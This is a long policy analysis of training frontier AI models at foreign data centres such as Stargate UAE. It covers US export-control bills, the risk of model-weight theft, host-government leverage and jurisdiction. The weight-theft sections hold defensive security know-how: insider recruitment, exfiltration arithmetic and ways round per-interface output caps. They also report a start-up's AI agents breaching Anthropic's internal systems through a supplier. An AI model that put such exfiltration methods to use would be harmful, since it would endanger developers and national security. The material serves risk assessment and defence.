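Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to address the shortage with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips. According to ExecutiveGov, an exporter would have had to give at least 15 business days' public notice, favor domestic buyers who could complete the purchase within 15 days, and confirm that no comparable domestic orders were outstanding.

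Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the act would lower the value of American chips because foreign buyers would know they could lose any deal at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* adds that the act would have covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The second objection is stronger because an American developer planning a frontier training run has little use for those chips.

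The GAIN AI Act might not have affected the Gulf. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, describes the Senate's text as giving American buyers priority over buyers in "countries of concern", a term that normally refers to China and other adversaries. G42 could have bought chips as before unless the UAE had been listed as one of those countries.

### Would subsidies pull the industry abroad?

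Warren and Rounds point out that American companies pioneered semiconductors, but the US share of world production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12%. They also cite solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, similarly says in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* that foreign governments have for decades paid for American technology to move abroad.

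These cases support different conclusions. Warren and Rounds say that China stole solar and battery technology and then built up its own industries. If so, the lesson is about theft, which keeping American factories at home might not have prevented. Chip factories are a closer parallel, because companies chose where to build them and governments competed for their business.

A data centre is easier to replace than a chip factory, though. Much of a chip factory's value lies in what its engineers have learned over years of production, while a data centre's value is mostly in purchased chips that soon fall behind. To stay at the frontier, the UAE would need new American chips every few years, and BIS could refuse to license them. Hosting data centres would therefore not be enough for the UAE to take over the industry.

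The power supply, the grid connections and a workforce that knows how to build large sites would remain in the Gulf. American developers are short of all three at home, so the second cluster in Abu Dhabi would be easier to justify than the first. Similarly, semiconductor subsidies need not move the industry all at once if each new plant makes the same place more attractive for the next.

Warren and Rounds also worry about jobs. Building a data centre abroad means less construction work at home if the company would otherwise have built it in the United States, but the loss is much smaller if local opposition or limited grid capacity would have blocked the American site.

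### Is total computing power a national asset?

Warren and Rounds argue that China quickly follows American advances in algorithms, so the United States owes its lead to abundant computing infrastructure. Goodrich goes further and says that whoever controls most of the world's computing will control the future of AI.

The reported agreement would move 500,000 chips a year out of the United States' reach if chips are counted by location, but 100,000 if they are counted by ownership. Counting by use could give an even lower figure, because OpenAI is to run its models on chips that G42 will probably own.

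For competition with China, the best measure is probably who uses the chips. A model that an American company trains in Abu Dhabi is still American, and the exports would narrow the US lead over China only if Chinese companies gained access to the chips. If power shortages would have left the chips idle at home, sending them to the Gulf could increase the computing power available to American developers. The Senate Democrats also worried that the Gulf states themselves could come to rival the United States in AI infrastructure. The chips for G42 matter more to that concern than those for Microsoft or Oracle.

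Location matters most in a dispute. Goodrich asks how much control a company has over server racks "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". An American owner has the legal right to use its chips but needs the host government's cooperation to do so. Capacity abroad is therefore worth less to the United States than the same capacity at home, even when an American company owns all of it. How much less depends on the host, so counting chips is not enough to determine it.

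### The case for selling

Supporters of the Gulf deals argued that China would supply the region if the United States did not. Warner and colleagues called this false, writing that China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered and that each was worse than its American-designed equivalent. Chavez, writing five months later, was less confident. He wrote that China was improving its chips and expanding its cloud business abroad, so the United States might be running out of time to establish partnerships in the Gulf.

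The Democrats had the stronger case for 2025, but it depended on China's chip output staying low. The warning that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers is also a weaker argument against a cap than against a ban. A Gulf buyer that gets half the American chips it wanted may look to China for the rest, but it would still have good reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

The Trump administration planned to spread an American "technology stack" (the chips, software and models that work together) around the world so that other countries would build on it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators call for robust security protocols over US-owned AI datacenters*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the administration was trying to help American companies compete abroad while protecting their intellectual property and sensitive US data. James Hewitt, a National Security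 Council spokesman, told Axios that American leadership in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive".

The Commerce and State Departments promised safeguards and said foreign data centres would need operators approved by the United States, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*. These measures address the fear of diversion but not the complaint that the data centres should have been in the United States. Nvidia came closer to addressing that complaint when it claimed that the deals would bring in tax revenue and help build AI infrastructure at home. Whether they do depends on where American companies spend the proceeds.

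### The bills in Congress at the end of 2026

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. The House version of the defence bill did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final package. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

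By then the mood in Congress had changed. Huang had stepped down for 11 days in November over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports to China.

On the day of the hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three export-control bills into the next defence bill. This was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The bills were not yet law as of 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

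The AI Overwatch Act, also led by Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from the Dutch company ASML. If the Match Act keeps Chinese chip production down, it would weaken the argument that Gulf buyers can easily turn to China.

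The Chip Security Act would apply directly to the UAE. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on advanced chips in any foreign country, so that officials can check whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose between methods such as location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections would need to be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knew the schedule could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Her objection seems right, although it would be hard to rearrange an Abu Dhabi campus with hundreds of thousands of chips before an inspection.

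A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government extend export controls to remote access, such as using chips over the internet, when it could seriously threaten national security, as Baker McKenzie explains. BIS had long treated the rental of computing power as outside its rules, so the bill would give any new controls a firmer legal basis. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as did Senator Dave McCormick's companion bill. The AI Overwatch Act now includes provisions, which McCormick supports, against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

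None of the four would make an American company keep most of its training capacity at home, as Warren and Rounds had asked. Warren nevertheless supports the three in the defence bill. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. If that power extends to the UAE, members could use it to stop a large shipment to Abu Dhabi, but they would have to block each licence separately.

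## Assessing the risk that model weights are stolen

The bills in Congress mostly aim to keep American chips away from Chinese users. They would do little to stop someone from copying a model's weights from a data centre where every chip is accounted for. A developer's board that has cleared the legal questions about a site in Abu Dhabi still has to assess how likely such a theft is there and how much more likely than in Texas.

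### What a thief would get

A training run that uses 100,000 GPUs for three months produces a file of model weights. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from late 2024, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said such files are a few gigabytes or terabytes in size. A two-terabyte model would fit on a portable hard drive, and Heim pointed out that whoever gets the file can reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs.

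*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights are the most important thing to protect at a site that holds them. They combine everything that makes a frontier model expensive, including computing power, data and improvements in method. A thief who has them needs only chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which the thief might work out from the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

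A shortage of chips would keep a Chinese company from serving hundreds of millions of customers with a stolen model. But it offers little protection against the uses that worry national-security officials most, hacking and weapons research, because these need far fewer copies of the model than a public chatbot does.

A checkpoint stolen late in training is nearly as useful as the final weights, but one from the first weeks is of little use without a large cluster to finish training it. A late checkpoint may come from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this makes little difference because anyone with the final weights can train the refusals away.

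Training methods are harder than weights to steal all at once, but also harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Heim calls new ideas "compute multipliers" because they let a developer get more out of the same chips.

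It is unclear how much a thief could do with only a written description of a method. Heim compared AI with ASML's chipmaking machines, which can't be built from stolen blueprints alone because technicians learn so much by doing. He thought this might be less true of AI, which is a younger field. If he is right, the theft of training code from a foreign server would be a serious loss even if the thief had no help from the engineers who wrote it.

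Chinese companies already get part of what they want without stealing model weights. They use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of another developer's model. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since late 2024, through ordinary access and networks of resellers. Distillation works the same way wherever the data centre is. It lowers the value of stealing a model that is already on sale, but it can't be used on the unreleased model at a training site, because the public doesn't yet have access to it.

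### How much security would be enough

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The levels are from 2024, but people in the field still use them. The SL5 measure in the table comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026); the other measures are RAND's.

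| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, very few people with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, encryption in use |
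| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks |

RAND defines a standard state operation as one that a leading country could carry out more than 100 times a year. Thiergart and colleagues compare the SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The upper limit of that budget is about 3% of what Epoch AI estimates the Abilene site cost to build, so the operation might be worth the money to a government that wanted a frontier model and could not buy the chips.

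Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

Nobody appears to have reached SL5. Thiergart and colleagues write for a non-profit task force that wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and they thank the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic for their contributions. They concentrate on measures that a company cannot add quickly, such as special buildings and new chip features. Any frontier training run before the task force's target date, whether in Abu Dhabi or Texas, would therefore lack full protection against a determined state.

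Harjas (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in the forum post *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a state could easily steal the leading developers' secrets, since start-ups have broken into these companies within hours. In July 2026, for example, the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts. The argument is convincing for code and internal documents, which many employees use every day, but less so for weights, which a company can store apart from its everyday systems and protect more strongly.

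### The October 2026 incidents

An incident at OpenAI shows that developers still need to improve security at their sites in the United States. On 30 September the company found a recording device hidden in a conference room at its offices. The FBI arrested one of its engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint alleges that he was near the room half a dozen times in September without permission to use it, but does not give a motive.

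Prosecutors have hinted at a link between the engineer and the Saudi state. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that they cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyers replied that this person was his wife's brother-in-law. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's. In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)).

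OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone cannot copy weights, but it can pick up methods and plans in San Francisco regardless of where the company trains its models.

In the second incident, a start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. They got in through an outside supplier's business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that the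 intruders never reached model weights or the code of its AI systems.

Cathedral sells security tools to the US government, so it benefits from an alarming story. Anthropic has the opposite interest, and it accused Cathedral of overstating the findings and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

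Neither incident is known to have exposed any weights, so neither proves that a spy could have stolen a model. But one involved an insider and the other a supplier, and RAND expects an SL3 system to withstand both kinds of threat. Being based in the United States clearly does not guarantee that level of security throughout a company.

### What a foreign site adds

Training in Abu Dhabi would leave these domestic risks in place. The researchers, the executives and most of the business software would stay in California, and hackers could still attack the company over the internet. The foreign building would add a second place from which to steal the model.

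If the host government wanted the weights, it could get people close to the machines in Abu Dhabi with much less risk of arrest than a foreign spy would face in Texas. The police in Abu Dhabi work for the host government, and G42 has close links to it. A foreign spy in Texas has to get past the guards without attracting the attention of the police or the FBI.

A host government could also recruit local staff and contractors to help steal the weights. A large site needs builders, electricians, cleaners and technicians, many of whom will be citizens or foreign residents of the host country. RAND's list of ways to recruit an insider includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. All of these happen in the United States too, but a government has far more influence over people whose families, visas and careers depend on it.

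Building abroad adds somewhat less supply chain risk than it first seems to, because most AI chips come from Taiwan and even a data center in Texas relies on imported hardware. A foreign site does add another customs service and more local suppliers of cables, cooling equipment and building materials. RAND wants the whole supply chain secured at SL3, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

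The host country's intelligence services may raise the risk more than anything else. RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government trying to steal weights secretly, but RAND warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will have a "significantly harder time" protecting theirs. The warning is about companies, but the reasoning also applies to rented data centres, because those services have the same power over a building whoever rents it. A site that would count as SL4 in Texas may therefore fall short of it in Abu Dhabi, even with identical locks, software and staff rules.

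The UAE has a reason not to steal a model. It depends on American chips, and if Washington caught it, it could lose the next shipment and a project worth tens of billions of dollars. That risk is a strong deterrent against a theft that is likely to be noticed, but a weaker one against quiet copying, because most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. China might also try to steal model weights from the site without the UAE's help, and G42's past ties to China are a reason to vet the company separately.

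Nobody can reliably estimate the extra risk from a foreign site. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human spies, which are the routes a foreign site makes easier to exploit. As an invented example, suppose the chance of theft during a run is 20% at home, and a foreign site adds an independent 5% chance. The total is then 24% (1 − 0.80 × 0.95), only slightly higher than without the foreign site. If the developer cuts the domestic risk to 2%, the total with the foreign site is about 7%, and most of that comes from abroad. The objection to foreign sites therefore grows stronger as security at home improves. At today's standards, a developer might reduce its risk more by improving security at its own offices than by refusing to build in the Gulf.

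### The defences and the six-month test

The security standards in BIS's withdrawn diffusion rule give a fairly concrete idea of what a licence for a foreign site could require. Under BIS's guidelines, a validated end user had to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used. This protects the weights from other customers of a shared cloud, who might include a hostile intelligence service.

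BIS also limited how fast information could leave. In the guidelines, an "interface" is any route by which somebody can use or read the weights, such as a chatbot service or an engineer's login. The company had to work out the rate of output each interface needed for its legitimate purpose, cap the output at that rate, and monitor it. If the cap was still high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API, which is a fixed set of requests that one program may make of another. Such an API might let a program ask the model a question but have no command for copying a file. The company also had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

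For a two-terabyte model, the threshold works out as follows:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds (half a year) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

An interface that can pass more than about 127 kilobytes a second must therefore be a narrow, reviewed API. A home connection of 100 megabits a second is about 100 times faster than that and could move the whole model in under two days.

127 kilobytes a second is a lot of text, though. At six bytes a word, it is about 21,000 words a second, enough for roughly 2,000 people receiving ten words a second each. Any popular chatbot exceeds that, so the test would have required every large inference service to sit behind a reviewed API. An ordinary engineer's login, which allows many kinds of command, would have had to stay below the threshold.

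The test has at least two weaknesses. It applies to each interface separately, so ten interfaces just under the limit could together transmit the full model in about 18 days. It also uses the size of the full model, but a thief might settle for a compressed copy that works almost as well. One such interface could transmit a copy a quarter of the size in about six and a half weeks.

Thiergart and colleagues address the first weakness with a hardware-enforced cap on all data leaving the area where the weights are kept, which they call a weight enclave. Even an undetected intruder who has defeated every other defence cannot send the weights out over the network in a useful time. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output the company legitimately needs to send out.

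Such a cap helps protect the weights against theft but makes it harder to protect a training run abroad against interruption. A developer worried about losing access to the site would want to send checkpoints home regularly. At 127 kilobytes a second, a single two-terabyte checkpoint would take six months to arrive, longer than most runs last. The draft standard requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers, so staff would have to fly drives from Abu Dhabi to the United States.

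The same cap might rule out splitting a training run between two countries. The authors confine each weight enclave to one building and forbid direct network links between enclaves. They say this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and list the problem among their open questions. If so, a developer could not reduce its exposure by doing half of a run in Texas and half in the Gulf, because both sites would hold the weights and would have to exchange large updates constantly.

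Staff vetting is the defence that depends most on location. BIS would have denied unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or any other country under a US arms embargo. People who had worked for companies from those countries would have needed extra checks. Neither rule covered the host country's own services, so a former Emirati intelligence officer could have passed. The required insider-threat programme might have caught such a person, but BIS evidently wrote the standards with China in mind.

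Thiergart and colleagues would go further, with five tiers of vetting, interviews with candidates and their referees, and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. Yet they doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states and suggest that the US government may have to help. In the United States, that help could include checks against official records, but in Abu Dhabi many of the relevant records belong to the host government, which may be the party the vetting is meant to guard against. A developer could partly avoid this problem by sending American staff to do the most sensitive jobs, but that would be expensive.

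### Protection against the owner of the building

Most of these measures assume that the attacker is an outsider, or an employee who has to avoid being seen. But the owner of the building controls the doors, the cameras, the power and often the guards. A limit on network output does not stop an owner who takes a server out of its rack.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Encryption in use, often called confidential computing, is supposed to protect the weights during calculation by making them readable only inside a protected part of the machine. The hardware also lets the developer verify remotely which chip it is and what software it is running, and the developer sends the keys only to machines that pass this check.

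Current products do not offer this protection against the machine's owner. Thiergart and colleagues write that chip vendors' threat models, the lists of attacks that a product should withstand, exclude physical attacks. They also report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation used for Astra, rely on the neighbouring general-purpose processor for some of their isolation. The protection is therefore useful against a hacker or a curious cloud administrator, but much less useful against a government laboratory that has physical possession of the machine.

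Tamper detection covers part of the gap. BIS required hardware and software that would "detect and defeat" tampering. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a chip could erase its sensitive data if somebody tried to open it, though they expect chipmakers to need years to develop such features. Reliable erasure would be valuable in Abu Dhabi because it would not require anyone's permission.

An alarm that only notifies somebody is less useful. BIS's guidelines called for either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, which makes sense against burglars in any country. If the host government opened a rack, an alarm might alert an engineer in San Francisco, but the people able to reach the rack within 15 minutes would be local.

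The American operators at Stargate UAE would still make it harder for the owner to steal weights secretly. If OpenAI's and Oracle's staff are in the building and keep their own records of who touches which machine, the owner cannot easily work on a server for a week unnoticed. Together with tamper detection, this could force the owner to either give up or act openly. If it acted openly, OpenAI could cut off the keys and the US government could stop chip shipments, although the host might also have a lawful way to demand access. BIS's storage clause did not distinguish between owning a facility and operating it. The two may protect equally well against an outside thief, but an operator facing a hostile owner would have little power to prevent a theft, even with good evidence of what happened.

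### Training compared with inference

The diffusion rule largely forbade training in Abu Dhabi and allowed inference there, which would be odd if theft of the finished weights were the only concern. Inference may expose the weights for longer, since a training run lasts a few months and a company may serve a popular model for a year or more. Inference also tends to involve more copies of the weights, and each site that holds one is another target.

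The strongest reason for treating training and inference differently is that inference is easier to confine. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the weights, so a company can put a copy-resistant interface in front of them. A chatbot service runs the same tested software every day and sends out only answers. A training run has to change the weights constantly, save checkpoints and let engineers investigate failures. More people and more software therefore need deep access, and their code contains the training methods.

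The model's age matters as well. A company usually serves models it has already released, which rivals can study and distil from outside. A training site holds the next model, and a thief who copied a late checkpoint might have it before the developer's own customers did. Thiergart and colleagues expect this difference to grow because they think a frontier model's value will come increasingly from automating research inside the company and less from selling access. If so, the most valuable models may be ones a developer never offers to the public.

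For inference, the developer can also choose which models to expose to theft. It could serve customers in the Gulf with last year's model or a smaller one, and keep the models with the most dangerous capabilities in the United States. A developer that does its largest training run in the Gulf can't limit the risk this way, because the weights held there are those of its best model.

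## Assessing what a host government could do to a running training job

A host government could openly interfere with an American developer's training run, through its tax office, courts or power company, and ask for a concession in return for stopping. It would not need to steal the model, and the concession might have nothing to do with AI. The developer's board therefore has to ask how much harm each kind of interference would do, and what would keep the government from using it.

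### From slow permits to seizure

A company that has already built in a country is easier for that country's government to regulate, inspect and negotiate with than one that serves the country from another continent, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) observe in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They offer this as a reason for democracies to host data centres, but it is also a reason for a developer to be careful about where it builds.

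The table ranks six steps from the mildest to the most severe. Contracts and local laws differ, so the entries are rough judgements.

| Step by the host | Main restraint | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying permits and visas | Very little, since officials usually have wide discretion | Weeks or months, and only if the site needs new staff or parts |
| Raising taxes or power prices | Any clause in the investment agreement that fixes the terms | At the next bill, while the run continues |
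| Ordering the company to hand over data or give access | Local court procedure, and US export rules that may forbid the company to comply | Days, possibly without stopping the run |
| Reducing or cutting the power | The power contract | Minutes |
| Replacing the operator | The operating contract and the terms of the US chip licences | Days, and the new operator would need the developer's code and keys |
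| Seizing the chips | The duty under international law to compensate the owner | Hours, while a claim for compensation takes years |

A developer could bear higher electricity charges, though they would be unwelcome. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling its electricity price would cost the owner $441 million, less than the $543 million cost of opening a year late. A host could therefore raise its prices considerably before a developer would think of leaving, and it might have a legitimate reason to do so. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a projection that AI data centres could use up to 11.6% of Saudi Arabia's electricity by 2030, at which point supplying them with cheap power could strain the budget. The law firm BCLP's overview, *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and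 Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026), recommends settling tariffs and surcharges in long-term agreements.

Legal orders, which the Brookings researchers also warn about, are more serious because they can apply to the model itself. A court could order the operator to hand over a checkpoint for a national-security inquiry. If US rules required a licence for that transfer, the operator would have to break either US law or the host country's, and only the host country's police could arrest its staff in Abu Dhabi.

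Cutting the power is the quickest step and the easiest to deny. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see an advantage in the UAE because officials there can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI infrastructure. The same officials could order utilities to give it the lowest priority and blame a summer peak in demand. If the utility cut power by only 20% and the computing slowed in proportion, a 100-day run would take 125 days. The developer might eventually win damages for breach of contract, but it could not recover the lost time.

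G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so the government would have little foreign property to expropriate. To seize the chips, it would only need G42 to evict its tenant, OpenAI. The international rules on expropriation mainly protect owners and investors, so OpenAI might be left with a claim for breach of contract against a company with close ties to the state. Microsoft and Oracle would have a stronger case over any chips they own there.

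A host could also put pressure on the US government rather than on one company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts of computing power to OPEC's oil exporters. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of world supply could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that supply offline.

### What an idle day costs

A threat to stop a run is worth roughly what the stoppage would cost the developer. For a one-gigawatt site, a quick estimate starts with a price of $45 billion and writes it off over four years:

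$45,000,000,000 ÷ 1,460 days ≈ $31 million a day

The price is about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn, which manufactures servers, expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The four-year lifespan is harder to defend, because the buildings and electrical equipment last much longer than the chips. Epoch AI's fuller model of an American site uses a separate lifespan for each group and adds running costs and the cost of capital.

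| Basis of the estimate, for one gigawatt | Cost a year | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion written off over four years | $11.3 billion | $31 million |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5 billion | $23 million |
| Epoch AI, if computing hardware lasts three years | $13 billion | $36 million |
| Epoch AI, if computing hardware lasts seven years | $7 billion | $19 million |
| Foxconn, depreciation only | $7.8 billion | $21 million |

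So $23 million a day is a better central figure than $31 million, though $31 million is within the range. An idle site would also save most of its electricity bill, but that is a small part of the total. Lost sales could exceed both figures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of Blackwell chips bring in nearly $200 million a month, which would be about $65 million a day for a gigawatt.

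A single training run may use only part of the site. Astra needed chips drawing roughly 206 megawatts, and those chips cost about $4.8 million a day at Epoch AI's rate. If the host stopped a run of that size for 30 days, the idle chips would cost about $144 million, or half a percent of what Epoch AI estimates the Abilene site cost to build.

A power cut would erase very little of the computation. If the system saves a checkpoint every three hours and the power fails just before the next one is due, a 90-day run loses about 0.14% of its work.

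The lost month would matter more to the developer than the lost money. Leading developers release new models several times a year, so a competitor may already have matched a model that comes out a month late. A host that understood this would make its demand late in the run, when the developer had a nearly finished model and a launch date. The developer might well pay more than $144 million to avoid the delay.

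The rental contract determines who pays for the idle chips. If OpenAI owes rent only for computing power it can use, a power cut would cost the owner of the chips, probably G42, millions of dollars a day. If OpenAI has to pay regardless, the host government could stop the run at OpenAI's expense. A clause suspending the rent whenever the host government causes the stoppage would give OpenAI useful protection at little expense.

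### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a foreign investor's bargaining power falls once its capital is fixed in place, so the original bargain becomes obsolete. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain the reasoning in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). Before it invests, a mining company can choose between countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Afterwards, the company can't take the mine away. Local people learn the business, local competitors appear, and the government begins to feel that it gave away too much. It then asks for more, from higher taxes to ownership of the mine.

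The nationalisations of the early 1970s seemed to prove Vernon right, but some investors still did better than others. In 1971, Chile nationalised the copper operations of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

The theory fits less well outside mining and oil. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms they got, but their position did not inevitably weaken over time. Where technology kept changing and the subsidiary belonged to a worldwide production network, the investor lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. Eden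 and colleagues cite Mexico's car industry as an example of such a gain. The government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter, and weaker once they had become part of the economy.

An AI cluster is more like the car plants than the copper mines. Copper keeps its value in the ground, but BCLP notes that new generations of AI hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months, and a host that drove out its American partners would have no domestic source of replacements. Buildings and grid connections fit Vernon's theory better, but they account for less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for the cost per gigawatt.

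In Abu Dhabi, much of the trapped capital would also belong to the host's side. If G42 owns the chips and the buildings, it has spent tens of billions of dollars on a site that depends on American suppliers and tenants, and it cannot leave. Vernon's theory treats the foreign company as the investor, but here OpenAI would be a tenant. This makes a gradual squeeze on OpenAI less likely than the theory suggests, at least while G42 has no other customer of that size.

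But the theory describes changes over years, and a training run lasts months. Whatever the long-term balance of power, the developer's bargaining position is weakest in the last weeks of a run. Kobrin's findings are reassuring about a host that wants a long relationship, but they offer little evidence about one that urgently needs a favour.

Eden and colleagues write that investors have protected themselves by steadily introducing new technology, taking on local partners, giving the government a share, and spreading sites over several countries. Stargate UAE already has a local partner with a link to the government. Delivering chips in yearly batches would keep new technology arriving, and a host that interfered would risk losing the next batch. Spreading sites is the most useful protection for a training run, because a developer with a second large cluster in Texas could credibly refuse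 the host's demands. It is also the most expensive, and that developer would have less reason to train in Abu Dhabi.

### Two governments with authority over one building

The UAE has legal authority over a data centre in Abu Dhabi because a state may regulate what happens within its borders. The United States can also claim some authority if an American company operates the site, because a state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies this principle to data, requiring American providers to answer US warrants even when the data is stored abroad. China has laws with a similar reach.

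Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far claims based on nationality extend. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the sources by hand, and found 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They recorded each project's operator, defined as a company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it.

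American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, and those operated by companies from the host country made up 11%. The researchers combined the 48% figure with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that Washington could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

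The 48% is uncertain, mainly because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. The share would be 48% if none of those sites had an American operator and 84% if all of them did. The dataset includes planned projects that may never open and probably misses many Chinese projects. It also uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, although a dollar buys different amounts of computing power in different countries. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

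Richardson and colleagues distinguish jurisdiction from control. A government with a legal claim still needs either the power to enforce it, a cooperative company, or an agreement with the other government. By their definition, Stargate UAE would count as a site with an American operator, because OpenAI and Oracle are to run it. American jurisdiction over the operator is more useful for ending a training run than for protecting one. Washington could order both companies to stop work there, and they would probably obey, but it could not order the local utility to keep the power on.

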